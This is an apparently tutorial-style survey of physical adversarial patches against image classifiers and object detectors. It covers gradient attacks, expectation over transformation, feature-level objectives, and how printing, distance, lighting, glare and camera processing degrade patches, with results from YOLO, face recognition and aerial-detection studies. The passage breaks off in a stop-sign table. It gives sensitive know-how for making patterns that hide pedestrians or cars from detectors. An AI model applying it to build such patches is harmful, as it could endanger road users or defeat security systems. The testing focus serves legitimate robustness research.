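# Physical adversarial examples under changing viewpoint and lighting, and attacks on intermediate features

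## What a physical adversarial example is, and what "feature-level" means

A physical adversarial example is an object or printed pattern designed to make a vision model err on camera images that include it. Examples include a sticker that makes an image classifier label a photograph of a banana "toaster" and a paint scheme that makes a detector miss a car. People can usually see the pattern, which works because it was optimised against one or more neural networks. An adversarial patch is a physical adversarial example confined to one visible region, usually a printed sheet or sticker.

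Such objects matter for driving, face recognition and surveillance, where an attacker may have no access to the computer but can easily put something in front of the camera. However, a printed pattern stays the same while the camera moves and the light changes, and many patterns that cause an error from one position fail from another.

### From pixels to feature maps to scores

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528 numbers. A convolutional neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer has small blocks of weights, called kernels. Each kernel slides across the input and produces one number at every position, and the resulting grid is called a feature map. In early layers, high values in a feature map tend to mark edges or spots of colour. Later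 layers take feature maps as their input, and high values there tend to mark larger structures, such as fur or a wheel. The last layers of a classifier reduce the feature maps to one score per class, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities.

An object detector computes feature maps in the same way but produces scores for many places in the image. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) describe its output for each object as a bounding box, a confidence score and a category. Detectors normally discard boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. An attacker can therefore remove a pedestrian from the output by pushing the confidence for that pedestrian below the threshold, without making the detector assign any particular wrong label.

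Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The tool for this is the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight. The same calculation can run one step further back, to the pixels. An attacker then holds the weights fixed and changes the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a quick recipe, the fast gradient method:

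$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $J$ the loss and $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Every value moves by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed the vulnerability to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a purely linear model with weights $w_i$, the same kind of change shifts the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Because the sum runs over all the pixel values, the shift can be large even when no single pixel changes visibly.

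### Access, transfer and success

Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the parameters and gradients of the victim model (the model under test), and black-box otherwise. A black-box attacker can work around the missing gradients in two ways.

An attacker who cannot inspect the victim model can query it and adjust the pattern according to the scores it returns. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a face patch made by a greedy search that used only similarity scores from a recognition model called ArcFace. The attacker can also optimise the pattern on a surrogate, a model they can inspect and use in place of the victim. This relies on transfer, meaning success on a model against which the attacker did not optimise. The face patch also transferred, as it worked on FaceNet, a second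 recognition model not used in the search. Papers call both methods "black-box", but they differ greatly in practice because querying a deployed system thousands of times may be impossible or may expose the attacker.

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which also reported evidence of transfer. The researchers looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ return a chosen label $l$, so that $f(x + r) = l$. In one experiment, they trained six small models on handwritten digits, distorted the digits until one model misread all of them, and gave the distorted digits to the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Between two networks of similar design but different width, the rate was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other, while random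 noise of greater magnitude caused no errors in either. Transfer was so uneven that the result for one pair of models was a poor guide to the result for another.

Attacks also differ in the error the attacker wants. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, and an untargeted attack for any wrong label. Attacks on detectors usually aim to make them miss an object. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) points out that targeted examples are typically much harder to transfer. They are also easier to interpret when they work, because a classifier with a thousand classes seldom outputs "toaster" by accident. An untargeted success could be an ordinary mistake, since those are common and become more common in poor light.

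The usual measure, attack success rate, is the share of test images or trials in which the intended error occurs when the adversarial pattern is present. It can overstate an attack's effect because it includes errors that would have happened anyway. Suppose that at dusk a detector misses a pedestrian in 50% of frames when the pedestrian carries a patch, and in 30% without the patch. The attack success rate is 50%, but the attack gain, which is that rate minus the rate of the same error without the pattern, is only 20 percentage points.

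### From printed perturbations to the universal patch

The early experiments fed altered image files directly into the network. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio altered images with the fast gradient method and two iterative variants, printed them, and photographed the prints with a phone. They then gave the photographs to Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the labelled images in ImageNet, which still misclassified a large fraction of them. The prints also misled a phone application for image recognition. But according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the prints seemed to work only when they were directly in front of the camera and light, distance and angle varied little.

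*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed Kurakin's procedure with an iPhone 13 Pro and limits of 2 to 16 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel values, but got worse results for plain perturbations. Printing destroyed the purely digital perturbations, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. When the attack instead computed its loss from the model's predictions on the printed and photographed images, the new perturbations worked on paper, in many cases driving accuracy to zero, but worked poorly as files. Differences in equipment may partly explain why plain perturbations survived printing better in Kurakin's experiment. For a tester, an attack's success or failure on a file is a poor guide to whether it will work on paper.

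Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the difference between the digital and the physical case into their definition. A digital adversarial example is $x + \delta$, an image plus a computed perturbation. A physical one reaches the model as

$$x_{adv} = x + R(M(\delta), c)$$

where $M$ is manufacture, for instance printing, $R$ is capture by a sensor, and $c$ stands for the conditions at that moment, such as light, angle, distance and weather. The attacker chooses $\delta$ once, and $c$ differs from frame to frame. (The plus sign is loose, because a sticker hides what lies behind it.) Very small perturbations tend to get lost in $M$ and $R$, so most physical attackers have given up on invisibility. They also cannot repaint the sky. Kurakin's prints carried changes across the whole picture, but in a real scene the attacker controls one object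 or one piece of it.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, built their attack around both facts. They allowed the pattern to be conspicuous and confined it to a small area. They defined an operator $A(p, x, l, t)$ that takes a patch $p$, applies a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of scale, and pastes the result at location $l$ in a photograph $x$. The attacker then searches for the patch with the highest value of

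$$F(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, l,\, t} \big[ \log P(y^{*} \mid A(p, x, l, t)) \big]$$

where $y^{*}$ is the target class and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs, locations and transformations drawn at random. In words: find the patch that gives the target class the highest log-probability on average, over random backgrounds, random transformations and random positions. The averaging over transformations is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), a method for optimising a pattern over many sampled views. The averaging over photographs makes the patch universal, which means that one patch serves for any scene.

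They optimised patches on five ImageNet classifiers. In the white-box version, they trained and tested the patches on all five. In the black-box version, they trained on four and tested on the fifth. Each point in their results comes from 400 test images with the patch placed at random. The optimised patches did far better than the control, a picture of a real toaster. In all of these trials, software pasted the patch onto a photograph, which is called an image-plane overlay.

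The physical part was much smaller. They printed a patch on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana. The prediction of VGG16, one of the five training models, changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. The attack transferred somewhat to a phone application that they had not optimised against, but only when the patch filled a significant fraction of the picture. They also advised readers to keep the patch within 20 degrees of upright.

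The experiments by Brown and his co-authors do not fully support their claim that the attack needs no prior knowledge of the lighting or the camera angle. They randomly shifted, rotated and scaled the patch, but did not simulate oblique views or changes of light. Their only physical evidence is a demonstration, for which they give no success rate at any angle or under any lighting condition. Many later attacks keep the structure of the patch objective but change the surface, the sampled conditions or the loss.

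Those later attacks target much more than classifiers. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports patches that were optimised jointly on two detectors and also substantially degraded detectors not used in the optimisation. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) covers tracking, infrared sensing and wearable patterns, and argues that one patch fooling one detector in a single colour image no longer describes the field well.

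### Three things that papers call "feature-level"

Brown's patch is an output-level attack because its objective depends only on the model's final scores. Other papers describe their attacks as working on "features", but they use the word for three procedures that differ in what the search adjusts and where it computes its objective.

| Type of attack | What the search adjusts | Where it computes the objective |
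|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Pixels of the patch or surface | Final scores |
| Feature-map | Pixels of the patch or surface | Intermediate feature maps, sometimes with final scores as well |
| Generator-latent | Internal code of an image generator | Usually final scores |
| Robust-feature insertion | An encoded picture of another class, and the way it blends into a photograph | Usually final scores |

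A feature-map attack has a simple form in early digital work by Sabour and colleagues, which *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives in symbols. Take a source image $I_s$ and a guide image $I_g$, and let $\phi_k(I)$ be the values that layer $k$ computes from image $I$. The attacker solves

$$\min_I \; \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

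where $\delta$ is now the largest change allowed to a pixel. The altered image still looks like the source to a person, while inside the network it resembles the guide. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses the same kind of distance and carries its gradient back from the chosen layer to the input image.

Physical feature-level attacks put the adversarial pattern on a surface instead of in an image file. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes a texture for a three-dimensional object by combining a "shallow" attack, which suppresses a network's final outputs, with a "deep" attack, which disrupts its feature maps. The paper argues that networks of different design often extract similar intermediate features, so a pattern that disrupts those features should transfer better than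 one fitted to a single network's decision boundary. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it concerns a change of model, not a change of viewing angle.

In a generator-latent attack, the attacker adjusts the internal code of an image generator, which then draws the pattern. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) use this method in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, and by "feature-level" they mean that a person can describe what the pattern shows, such as coloured balls. Robust-feature insertion is based on the idea that some patterns stay predictive of a class when the image is disturbed, and that different models tend to share them. In *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024) extract such features of a target class, lay them over a photograph of something else and print the result. In both cases, "feature" describes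 what goes into the picture. Both groups compute their attack loss from the classifier's final scores, so their methods are output-level when classified by where the objective is located.

None of these methods lets a physical attacker edit the victim's feature maps directly. In a feature-map attack on a surface texture $T$, which a renderer turns into an image $I$, the gradient follows the chain

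$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial T} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi} \cdot \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial I} \cdot \frac{\partial I}{\partial T}$$

through the surrogate's feature maps $\phi$, and the only thing that the attacker updates at the end of it is $T$. After printing, the surrogate has no further role, and neither does the generator, if there was one. A camera photographs the surface, and the victim computes its own feature maps from the photograph. A tester can therefore put any two patterns through the same trial, whatever method produced them.

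The term "robust" needs as much care as "feature-level". Liu and colleagues regard variation in view and light as a problem that rendering and EOT have largely solved, and they direct their feature objective at transfer. An attack can be robust in the sense that it transfers well and still fail when the camera moves two metres to the left. A tester needs to know the operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which a fixed, deployed pattern succeeds. This includes which views and lights allow a particular print to cause the error, and how much more often the error occurs with the print than in the bare scene. Testing whether a feature-level method widens the envelope requires a comparison that keeps the pattern size, printing, victim and views sampled during optimisation the same, since a bigger patch or a broader set of training views could widen it even if the feature objective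 had no effect.

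## Why a patch stops working when the view or the light changes

Before an attacker's pattern reaches the victim model, it is printed, lit, captured through a lens by a sensor, processed by the camera's software and usually resized. The definition by Wang and colleagues in the previous section combines every step after printing into one function, $R$, with the viewing conditions $c$ as its input. It helps to consider these steps separately, because each damages the pattern differently and the failures look different in a test.

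| Step | What the pattern loses | How the loss shows in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Colours outside the range of the inks, and the finest dots | The patch fails even close up, face-on and in good light |
| Illumination | Differences in colour and brightness between its parts | Success changes when only the lamp or the sun changes |
| Projection | Pixels, because the image of the patch shrinks with distance and narrows with angle | A larger print of the same file restores success |
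| Sampling by lens and sensor | Fine detail, and in dim light a clean signal | A blurred or noisy copy of the file also fails on the computer |
| Camera processing | Its original colours and texture | Two cameras in the same place give different results |
| Resizing for the model | More fine detail | Success returns when the model receives the full-size frame |
| The model itself | Its fit to the model's gradient | A random pattern of the same size does about as well |

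### From the file to the paper

Printing happens once, so its errors are the same in every frame. Inks cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can, and neighbouring dots of ink run together. Attackers usually prepare for this by adding two penalties to the loss. The non-printability score grows when the patch contains colours that the printer cannot make. Total variation grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels:

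$$TV = \sum \sqrt{h^2 + v^2}$$

where the sum runs over all the pixels of the patch, and $h$ and $v$ are the differences in value between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. A patch with low total variation consists of smooth areas, which printers and cameras both handle better than speckle.

Colour errors alone do limited harm to a patch with strong contrast. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, Shao (2023) optimised patches on one copy of the image classifier ResNet-50 and tested them on a separately trained copy, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each patch covered 70 by 70 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Random colour errors of 10%, added to simulate an inaccurate printer, lowered the attack success rate from 89.4% to 87.6%, and errors of 20% lowered it to 83.3%. A less conspicuous patch, restricted to about a quarter of the brightness range, started at 74.2%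 and fell to 27.3% with errors of 20%. The tests used digital images rather than printed patches, but they suggest that an inconspicuous patch tolerates colour errors much less well than a garish one.

### How many pixels the patch gets

For a small flat patch near the centre of the picture, the width in pixels is

$$w = \frac{f \, W \cos\theta}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $W$ the real width of the patch, $d$ its distance from the camera, and $\theta$ the angle by which it is turned away from facing the camera. Take a patch 30 cm wide and a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. At 5 m the patch is $1{,}000 \times 0.3 / 5 = 60$ pixels wide. Many detectors then shrink the frame before they process it. If the frame goes from 1,920 to 640 pixels across, only a third of the patch's width remains.

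| Position of the patch | Width in the camera frame | Width after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m, face-on | 60 pixels | 20 pixels |
| 5 m, turned by 60° | 30 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 20 m, face-on | 15 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 20 m, turned by 60° | 7.5 pixels | 2.5 pixels |

Turning the patch about a vertical axis narrows it in the image but doesn't change its height. A square patch 20 m away and turned 60° is therefore 2.5 pixels wide and 5 pixels tall in the model's input, while the same patch at 5 m, face-on, covers 3,600 pixels in the camera frame.

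Attackers often optimise a patch as an image file a few hundred pixels on a side. If the file is 300 pixels wide, each camera pixel averages a block of 5 by 5 file pixels at 5 m, and 20 by 20 at 20 m. A claim that a patch "works at 20 metres" means little without the focal length and the model's input size. With a telephoto lens whose focal length is 4,000 pixels, the 30 cm patch at 20 m is again 60 pixels wide, as it was at 5 m.

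### Fine detail disappears first

Halving an image by averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels turns a row of one-pixel stripes, with values 0, 1, 0, 1, into 0.5, 0.5, which is plain grey. Two-pixel stripes, 0, 0, 1, 1, become 0, 1 and survive, but only if the pairs line up with the stripes. If the pattern shifts by one pixel, each pair contains a 0 and a 1, so the result is grey again. In the example camera, a turn of about 0.06 degrees shifts the pattern by one pixel. Four-pixel stripes survive any such shift, with some grey at their edges.

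Some resizing software keeps every second pixel instead of averaging neighbouring pixels. One-pixel black and white stripes then become solid black or solid white, depending on which pixels the software keeps. This is an example of aliasing, in which fine detail turns into a coarse pattern that isn't on the paper. Camera makers suppress aliasing with a filter that blurs the light slightly before it reaches the sensor. Each sensor element then averages the light that falls on it. The blur has a fixed size on the sensor, so it covers a larger share of a more distant patch.

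Attackers have often ignored this. They usually simulate a distant patch by shrinking the file to the right size and pasting it into a photograph. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, checked how realistic that is. They printed 54 images, photographed them at seven distances from 4 to 40 m, and used 45 of them to fit a simulation with 15 adjustable parameters. The simulation covers haze, the two kinds of blur and the filters cameras apply to make pictures more attractive. On the other nine images, this simulation's error stayed near 0.11 at every distance, while the error of simple shrinking rose from about 0.11 to 0.16 as distance grew.

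The haze part has a simple form. An object of colour $I_0$ at distance $d$ under a sky of colour $P_{sky}$ appears as

$$I_d = I_0 \, e^{-\beta d} + P_{sky} \, (1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $\beta$ depends on the air. All differences within the pattern shrink by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$. In clear air the factor is close to 1 at 40 m. In fog with $\beta = 0.01$ per metre it is 0.67, so a third of the contrast is gone.

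Cheng and colleagues then optimised patches against the detector YOLOv5 and had people hold prints of 72 by 50 cm at distances from 3.5 to 41 m. The average attack success rate over all distances was 22% when the optimisation used simple shrinking and 65% when it used the fitted simulation. The prints were the same size in both cases, so much of the failure at long range came from inaccurate simulation during optimisation rather than a lack of pixels. Adding more random variation did not make up for the wrong blur. Success fell to 10% when the simulated changes of colour and noise were made three times stronger, and to 8% when they were made ten times stronger.

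A patch's coarse shapes and fine texture both reach the model at close range, but only the coarse shapes do at long range. Cheng and colleagues found that different coarse shapes worked best at each range. They changed the training to reserve the coarse shapes for long range and the fine texture for short range, which raised the average to 74%. A random pattern scored 5%.

### Building patches from larger pieces

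If cameras average away fine detail, an attacker can leave it out of the patch. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) constrains patches to superpixels, which are small irregular regions of a single colour. The SLIC algorithm forms them by grouping pixels that are close in both position and colour, then giving each group its mean colour. Earlier attacks fixed the regions before optimisation, whereas Bagley and colleagues let the boundaries change during it.

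For this they needed the gradient through the clustering step. Let $C$ be one colour channel of the patch before clustering and $\hat{C}$ the same channel afterwards. Let $A$ be the table that assigns pixels to superpixels, and $\Gamma$ a diagonal matrix with one over the number of pixels in each superpixel. If small changes do not move a pixel to another group, then

$$\frac{\partial \hat{C}}{\partial C} = A \, \Gamma \, A^{\top}$$

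Every pixel in a superpixel receives the average of that superpixel's gradients. Gradients that alternate in sign from pixel to pixel cancel out, while the part shared across the region remains. A camera averages the pattern in much the same way, so the optimisation can focus on detail that may survive being photographed.

They optimised the patches against YOLOv2, an older detector, and first tested them on digital images. They measured average precision (AP), which summarises how completely and accurately a detector finds objects, so a lower AP means a stronger attack. Because they treated the detector's own output on clean photographs as the correct answer, the clean AP is 100% by definition.

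| Patch | AP of YOLOv2 on files |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 92.23% |
| AdvPatch, a 2019 patch by Simen Thys and colleagues that many papers use as a baseline | 24.97% |
| AdvPatch without the printability penalty | 44.60% |
| Superpixels applied after the optimisation | 30.64% |
| Superpixels during the optimisation, two settings | 22.23% and 16.28% |

The superpixel patches also lacked the printability penalty, so they should be compared with the version of AdvPatch at 44.60%. That comparison favours superpixels, perhaps too much. The two versions of AdvPatch differ by 20 points, although the penalty should hardly matter in a test without a printer, which suggests that single patches vary considerably from one optimisation to the next. The attack was weak with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels, and using more than that brought no further gain.

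The physical test by Bagley and colleagues is a useful model for other testers. They placed a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled lighting, so that they could show different patches in the same place on a figure that did not move. They filmed from 2 to 9 m away, from 45° on either side and from 20° above and below, and recorded the detector's highest score in each frame. They used a black screen and a patch of random noise as baselines. Because the patches are shown on a screen, which produces its own light, this protocol leaves out printing and most of the effect of illumination, and mainly tests the loss of pixels.

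The superpixel patches lowered the detector's scores more than AdvPatch at most distances and angles. All the patches tended to lose effect as the camera moved back, but the scores also fell with the black screen and with random noise, so a falling score at 9 m does not by itself show that an attack works. The curves were uneven, with large spikes for some cut-outs. The researchers expected the attack to weaken steadily as the camera moved to the side, but this was only roughly true. Some patches still worked at the extreme angles, which surprised the researchers. It is not so surprising given the formula above, since a turn of 45° leaves 71% of the patch's apparent width, while moving from 2 to 9 m leaves 22%.

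When the researchers used real people instead of cut-outs, both the superpixel patch and AdvPatch failed under most of the movements and rotations they tried. They also ran physical tests on detectors other than YOLOv2 but judged the results too poor to report. On digital images, the same patches had cut the AP of two small YOLOv5 models to between 27% and 44%.

### Colour, brightness and glare

The value that a camera records for a point on the patch depends on the ink, the light and the sensor together. For colour channel $k$ (red, green or blue), in simplified form,

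$$v_k = \min\Big(1, \; g_k \, t \int E(\lambda) \, \rho(\lambda) \, S_k(\lambda) \, d\lambda \Big)$$

Here $E$ is the strength of the light at wavelength $\lambda$, $\rho$ is the share of that light the surface reflects, and $S_k$ is the sensitivity of the sensor. The exposure $t$ scales all the channels, and the white balance $g_k$ scales each channel separately to make white objects look white. The minimum represents clipping, because the camera cannot record anything brighter than its maximum, which is set to 1 here.

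A camera sensor adds up the product of light and reflectance across wavelengths, so a coloured lamp can erase parts of a pattern. For example, a red region might reflect 80% of red light and 10% of green and blue, while a green region reflects 80% of green light and 10% of red and blue. Under white light, the camera records (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the red region and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for the green one. Under a pure blue lamp, it records (0, 0, 0.1) for both. Software that changes the hue of the white-light photograph doesn't reproduce this effect, because it turns red into blue and green into red, which leaves the two regions as distinct as they were.

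Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested how closely such digital changes match real ones. They set up a fixed indoor scene with objects such as a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and a picture of a person, and added a printed patch designed to suppress all of YOLOv3's detections. They changed the colour of the light with an RGB lamp. They then used a small neural network to search for the digital changes in hue, brightness, contrast and saturation that best reproduced the real photographs, and compared the detector's results on the two sets of images. They measured these results by mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over the types of object.

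In their main example, YOLOv3 reached an mAP of 0.40 with the patch under real coloured light and 0.14 in the digital imitation, so the digital test greatly exaggerated the attack's strength. They call this a 64% discrepancy. The figure may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one scene and the network that chose the digital settings had learned from only 23 photographs. Some of the gap may come from a poor match between the digital settings and the real light, rather than from a limit on what digital changes can reproduce.

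Their sweep across the whole range of hues is better evidence. Under the real lamp, the patch stopped working between about 200 and 300 degrees on the colour circle, roughly from blue to magenta. Digital changes disturbed it only slightly, and in a different range, between 150 and 200 degrees. Schack and colleagues suggest that the patch failed because the photographs used to make it contained few red or violet scenes. The cause could also be the effect in the example above, where a bluish lamp darkens the reds, yellows and greens of a print until they look alike, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

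Dimmer light lowers all of a patch's recorded values in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. Glare is worse because it adds a roughly constant amount to every value. Suppose the camera records two neighbouring regions at 0.2 and 0.8, a contrast of 0.6. Glare that adds 0.5 raises them to 0.7 and 1.3, and the camera clips the second value to 1.0, which reduces the contrast to 0.3. Software can't recover the difference lost to clipping. A shorter exposure would have avoided the clipping and recorded about 0.54 and 1.0, a contrast of 0.46.

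Schack and colleagues also found that bright scenes weaken a patch more than dark ones. They fixed the camera's exposure and raised the light in the room from 4 to 61 lux. Dim light had little effect on the patch, but when the picture became bright enough to clip, the detector performed as well as it did without a patch. A digital version of the patch kept working over the whole range. A camera with automatic exposure would have darkened the picture, and the patch might have kept working, so a tester needs to know which setting the deployed camera uses.

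In Shao, a uniform shift of colour changed the success rate only from 89.4% to 90.8%, which is compatible with the finding on hue. Shao added the same number to every value in the patch and made sure that nothing clipped, so the differences within the pattern stayed the same, whereas a coloured lamp changes them. Together, the two results suggest that a model responds more to the contrasts inside a patch than to its overall colour.

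Outdoors, a patch can work much less well in the sun than in the shade, or about equally well in both. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, laid printed patches on car roofs and filmed them from about 40 m above a side street and from a drone about 60 m above a car park. They divided the detector's average score for the car with the patch by its average score without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. In the car park, the ratio was 0.509 in one sunny trial and 0.208 in a trial in the shade. On the side street, one pair of trials gave 0.251 in the sun and 0.255 in the shade, and another gave 0.285 and 0.197. The patch was weaker in the sun in two of these three comparisons, which is consistent with glare and clipping, but there were too few trials to estimate the size of the effect.

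### The same scene through different cameras

The raw image from a sensor is noisy. *ISPCloak* (2026) describes two kinds of noise: shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of photons and grows with the signal, and read noise, which comes from the electronics and does not depend on the signal. Both matter more in dim light. Shot noise is about 1% of the signal for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons, but about 10% for one that collects 100, which is enough to hide faint texture.

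The camera's image signal processor (ISP) then turns the raw data into a picture. Most sensors measure only one colour at each point, so the ISP fills in the other two from neighbouring points. It also removes noise, sets the white balance, adjusts contrast and often sharpens edges. Noise removal is a particular problem for an adversarial pattern, since fine speckle looks much like noise. The ISP's settings differ between manufacturers.

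Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, photographed the same scene with two cameras and four phones. One person carried a patch and another did not. They took 20 pictures of each patch with each device and ran YOLOv5 on them. The detector's results for the person without a patch were fairly stable. Its results for the person with a patch were not:

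| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Their patch, without simulated camera processing | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| Their patch, full method | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

With 20 pictures, each success is five percentage points, so the difference between 10% and 20% is only two pictures and is not meaningful. The difference for AdvPatch between the Canon and the iPhone is seven pictures against none, which is hard to attribute to chance, although pictures from the same session are not fully independent. The full method trained a network to imitate an ISP with six adjustable settings. It then alternated between improving the patch and searching for the settings that weakened it most.

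In Wei and colleagues' tests on image files, simulated camera processing made AdvPatch more successful, which does not support their conclusion that processing inherently weakens attacks. The patch succeeded on 19.7% of people in the original images and on 22.9% to 38.3% after processing, depending on which of four kinds they simulated. Random noise also did slightly better after processing, but AdvPatch's lead over it still grew from 12.4 points to between 14.4 and 23.4. When they applied JPEG compression to the physical photographs as a defence, the success rate of the patch made without simulated processing rose from 70.0% to 90.8%. Because processing can strengthen or weaken a patch, a test with one camera is a poor guide to how the patch will do with another, even if the attack failed in the test.

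*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) offers a cleaner demonstration because it leaves out the scene and the lens. The attackers added perturbations directly to raw sensor data and tuned them to one image signal processor (ISP). When they sent the same altered data through several ISPs, the resulting disturbances had similar large-scale structure, but only the one from the targeted ISP fooled the classifier.

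### Why the model reacts so strongly

The explanation lies in how an attacker builds the pattern. For a small change $\delta$ to an image, the change in the model's score is approximately

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_i g_i \, \delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the score with respect to pixel value $i$. The fast gradient method matches the sign of every $\delta_i$ to that of $g_i$, so all the terms add up. Random noise of the same size has no such alignment, and most of its terms cancel. With 10,000 values and gradients of equal size, the total for random noise is typically about a hundredth of the total for the aligned pattern.

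Anything that disturbs the alignment makes the attack more like random noise. If a fraction $q$ of the values ends up with the wrong sign, again with gradients of equal size, the effect falls to $1 - 2q$ of its original size. It is halved when a quarter of the signs are wrong and disappears when half are wrong. Fine patterns are the most sensitive to misalignment. If the signs alternate from one pixel to the next, a shift of one pixel makes every sign wrong, and the pattern pushes the score in the opposite direction. If they alternate in blocks eight pixels wide, the same shift makes only one sign in eight wrong, and 75% of the effect remains.

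The gradient also changes, because a new angle or background gives a new image with a different gradient. An attacker who optimises for many pictures at once, as in EOT, gets a pattern that is less tuned to any one of them. Visible patches are far too strong for the linear formula to hold exactly, but it still explains why a slight blur that a person would barely notice can weaken a patch more than an obvious change of colour. In Shao's tests, a blur over 3 by 3 pixels cut the success rate from 89.4% to 47.8%, and for the muted patch from 74.2% to 10.1%.

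### Telling a damaged pattern from a smaller one

Moving the camera back or to the side spoils the alignment and makes the patch cover less of the picture. Shao's blur test isolates the damage to the pattern, because the patch covered the same area before and after. In another of Shao's tests, enlarging the finished muted patch from 70 to 112 pixels by interpolation raised the success rate from 74.2% to 88.4%. Interpolation adds no new detail, so the improvement came from the larger area.

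Physical tests seldom separate the two, but some of the angle measurements by Schack and colleagues are hard to explain by the loss of visible area alone. They placed a second type of patch directly over single objects and recorded YOLOv5's confidence in each object. For the tennis racket, the confidence was 0.915 without a patch and 0.134 with the patch facing the camera. When they tilted the patch by 30° in one direction, the confidence rose to 0.766, although this tilt removes only 13% of the visible area. For the cup, the confidence was 0.781 without a patch. It was 0.659 when they turned the patch by 60° to one side and 0.140 when they turned it by 60° to the other, although the visible area is the same in both positions. The cause may be reflections from the lamp or the way the turned patch overlapped the object.

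Even a random patch hides part of the object, which is a further reason to test one. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the detector's mAP for cars was 56.22% without patches, 20.01% with a random patch on the roof and 5.98% with an optimised patch of the same size. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern, but the random patch alone lowered mAP by 36 points, compared with 50 for the optimised one. The average reduction in the detector's score for each car supports their explanation better, at 72.59% with the optimised patch and 29.06% with the random one.

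Their comparison of positions shows how losing pixels can change which patch position works best. When the patches were added to image files, long strips on the ground around the car reduced the score by 85.51%, more than the roof patch did. In the physical trials in the sun on the side street, the roof patches did better, leaving 0.251 and 0.285 of the original score, compared with 0.429 and 0.748 for the strips. Woo and Lee credit the roof patch's more consistent visibility. The strips were also only 20 cm wide. From 40 m, a camera with the focal length in the earlier example would have recorded them as 5 pixels wide, and the roof patch as about 30 by 21 pixels.

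## Optimising a pattern over many views and lights

Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether a physical adversarial example could still fool a model as the camera moved. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that perturbed stop signs seldom fooled a detector as a car approached them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) responded in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* with expectation over transformation (EOT) and a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most sides. Many later attacks use EOT in some form, but the turtle result did not resolve all the doubts raised by the stop-sign experiments.

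### Stop signs that a moving camera still recognised

Lu and colleagues photographed 180 stop signs from a car. They computed perturbations against the detector YOLO for 100 of the photographs, using the fast gradient method, an iterative version of it, and the L-BFGS search from Szegedy and colleagues' original experiments. They computed perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier for another 30. They allowed unusually large changes so that a failure could not be attributed to weak perturbations. They printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 m, and ran YOLO on all the photographs. Because the prints were small, these distances correspond to several metres for a real sign.

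YOLO missed many unaltered signs too, so the table adds the attack gain, worked out from the published detection rates.

| Signs | Missed at 0.5 m | Gain (points) | Missed at 1.5 m | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100, unaltered | 35% | | 72% | |
| Fast gradient, against YOLO | 43% | 8 | 71% | −1 |
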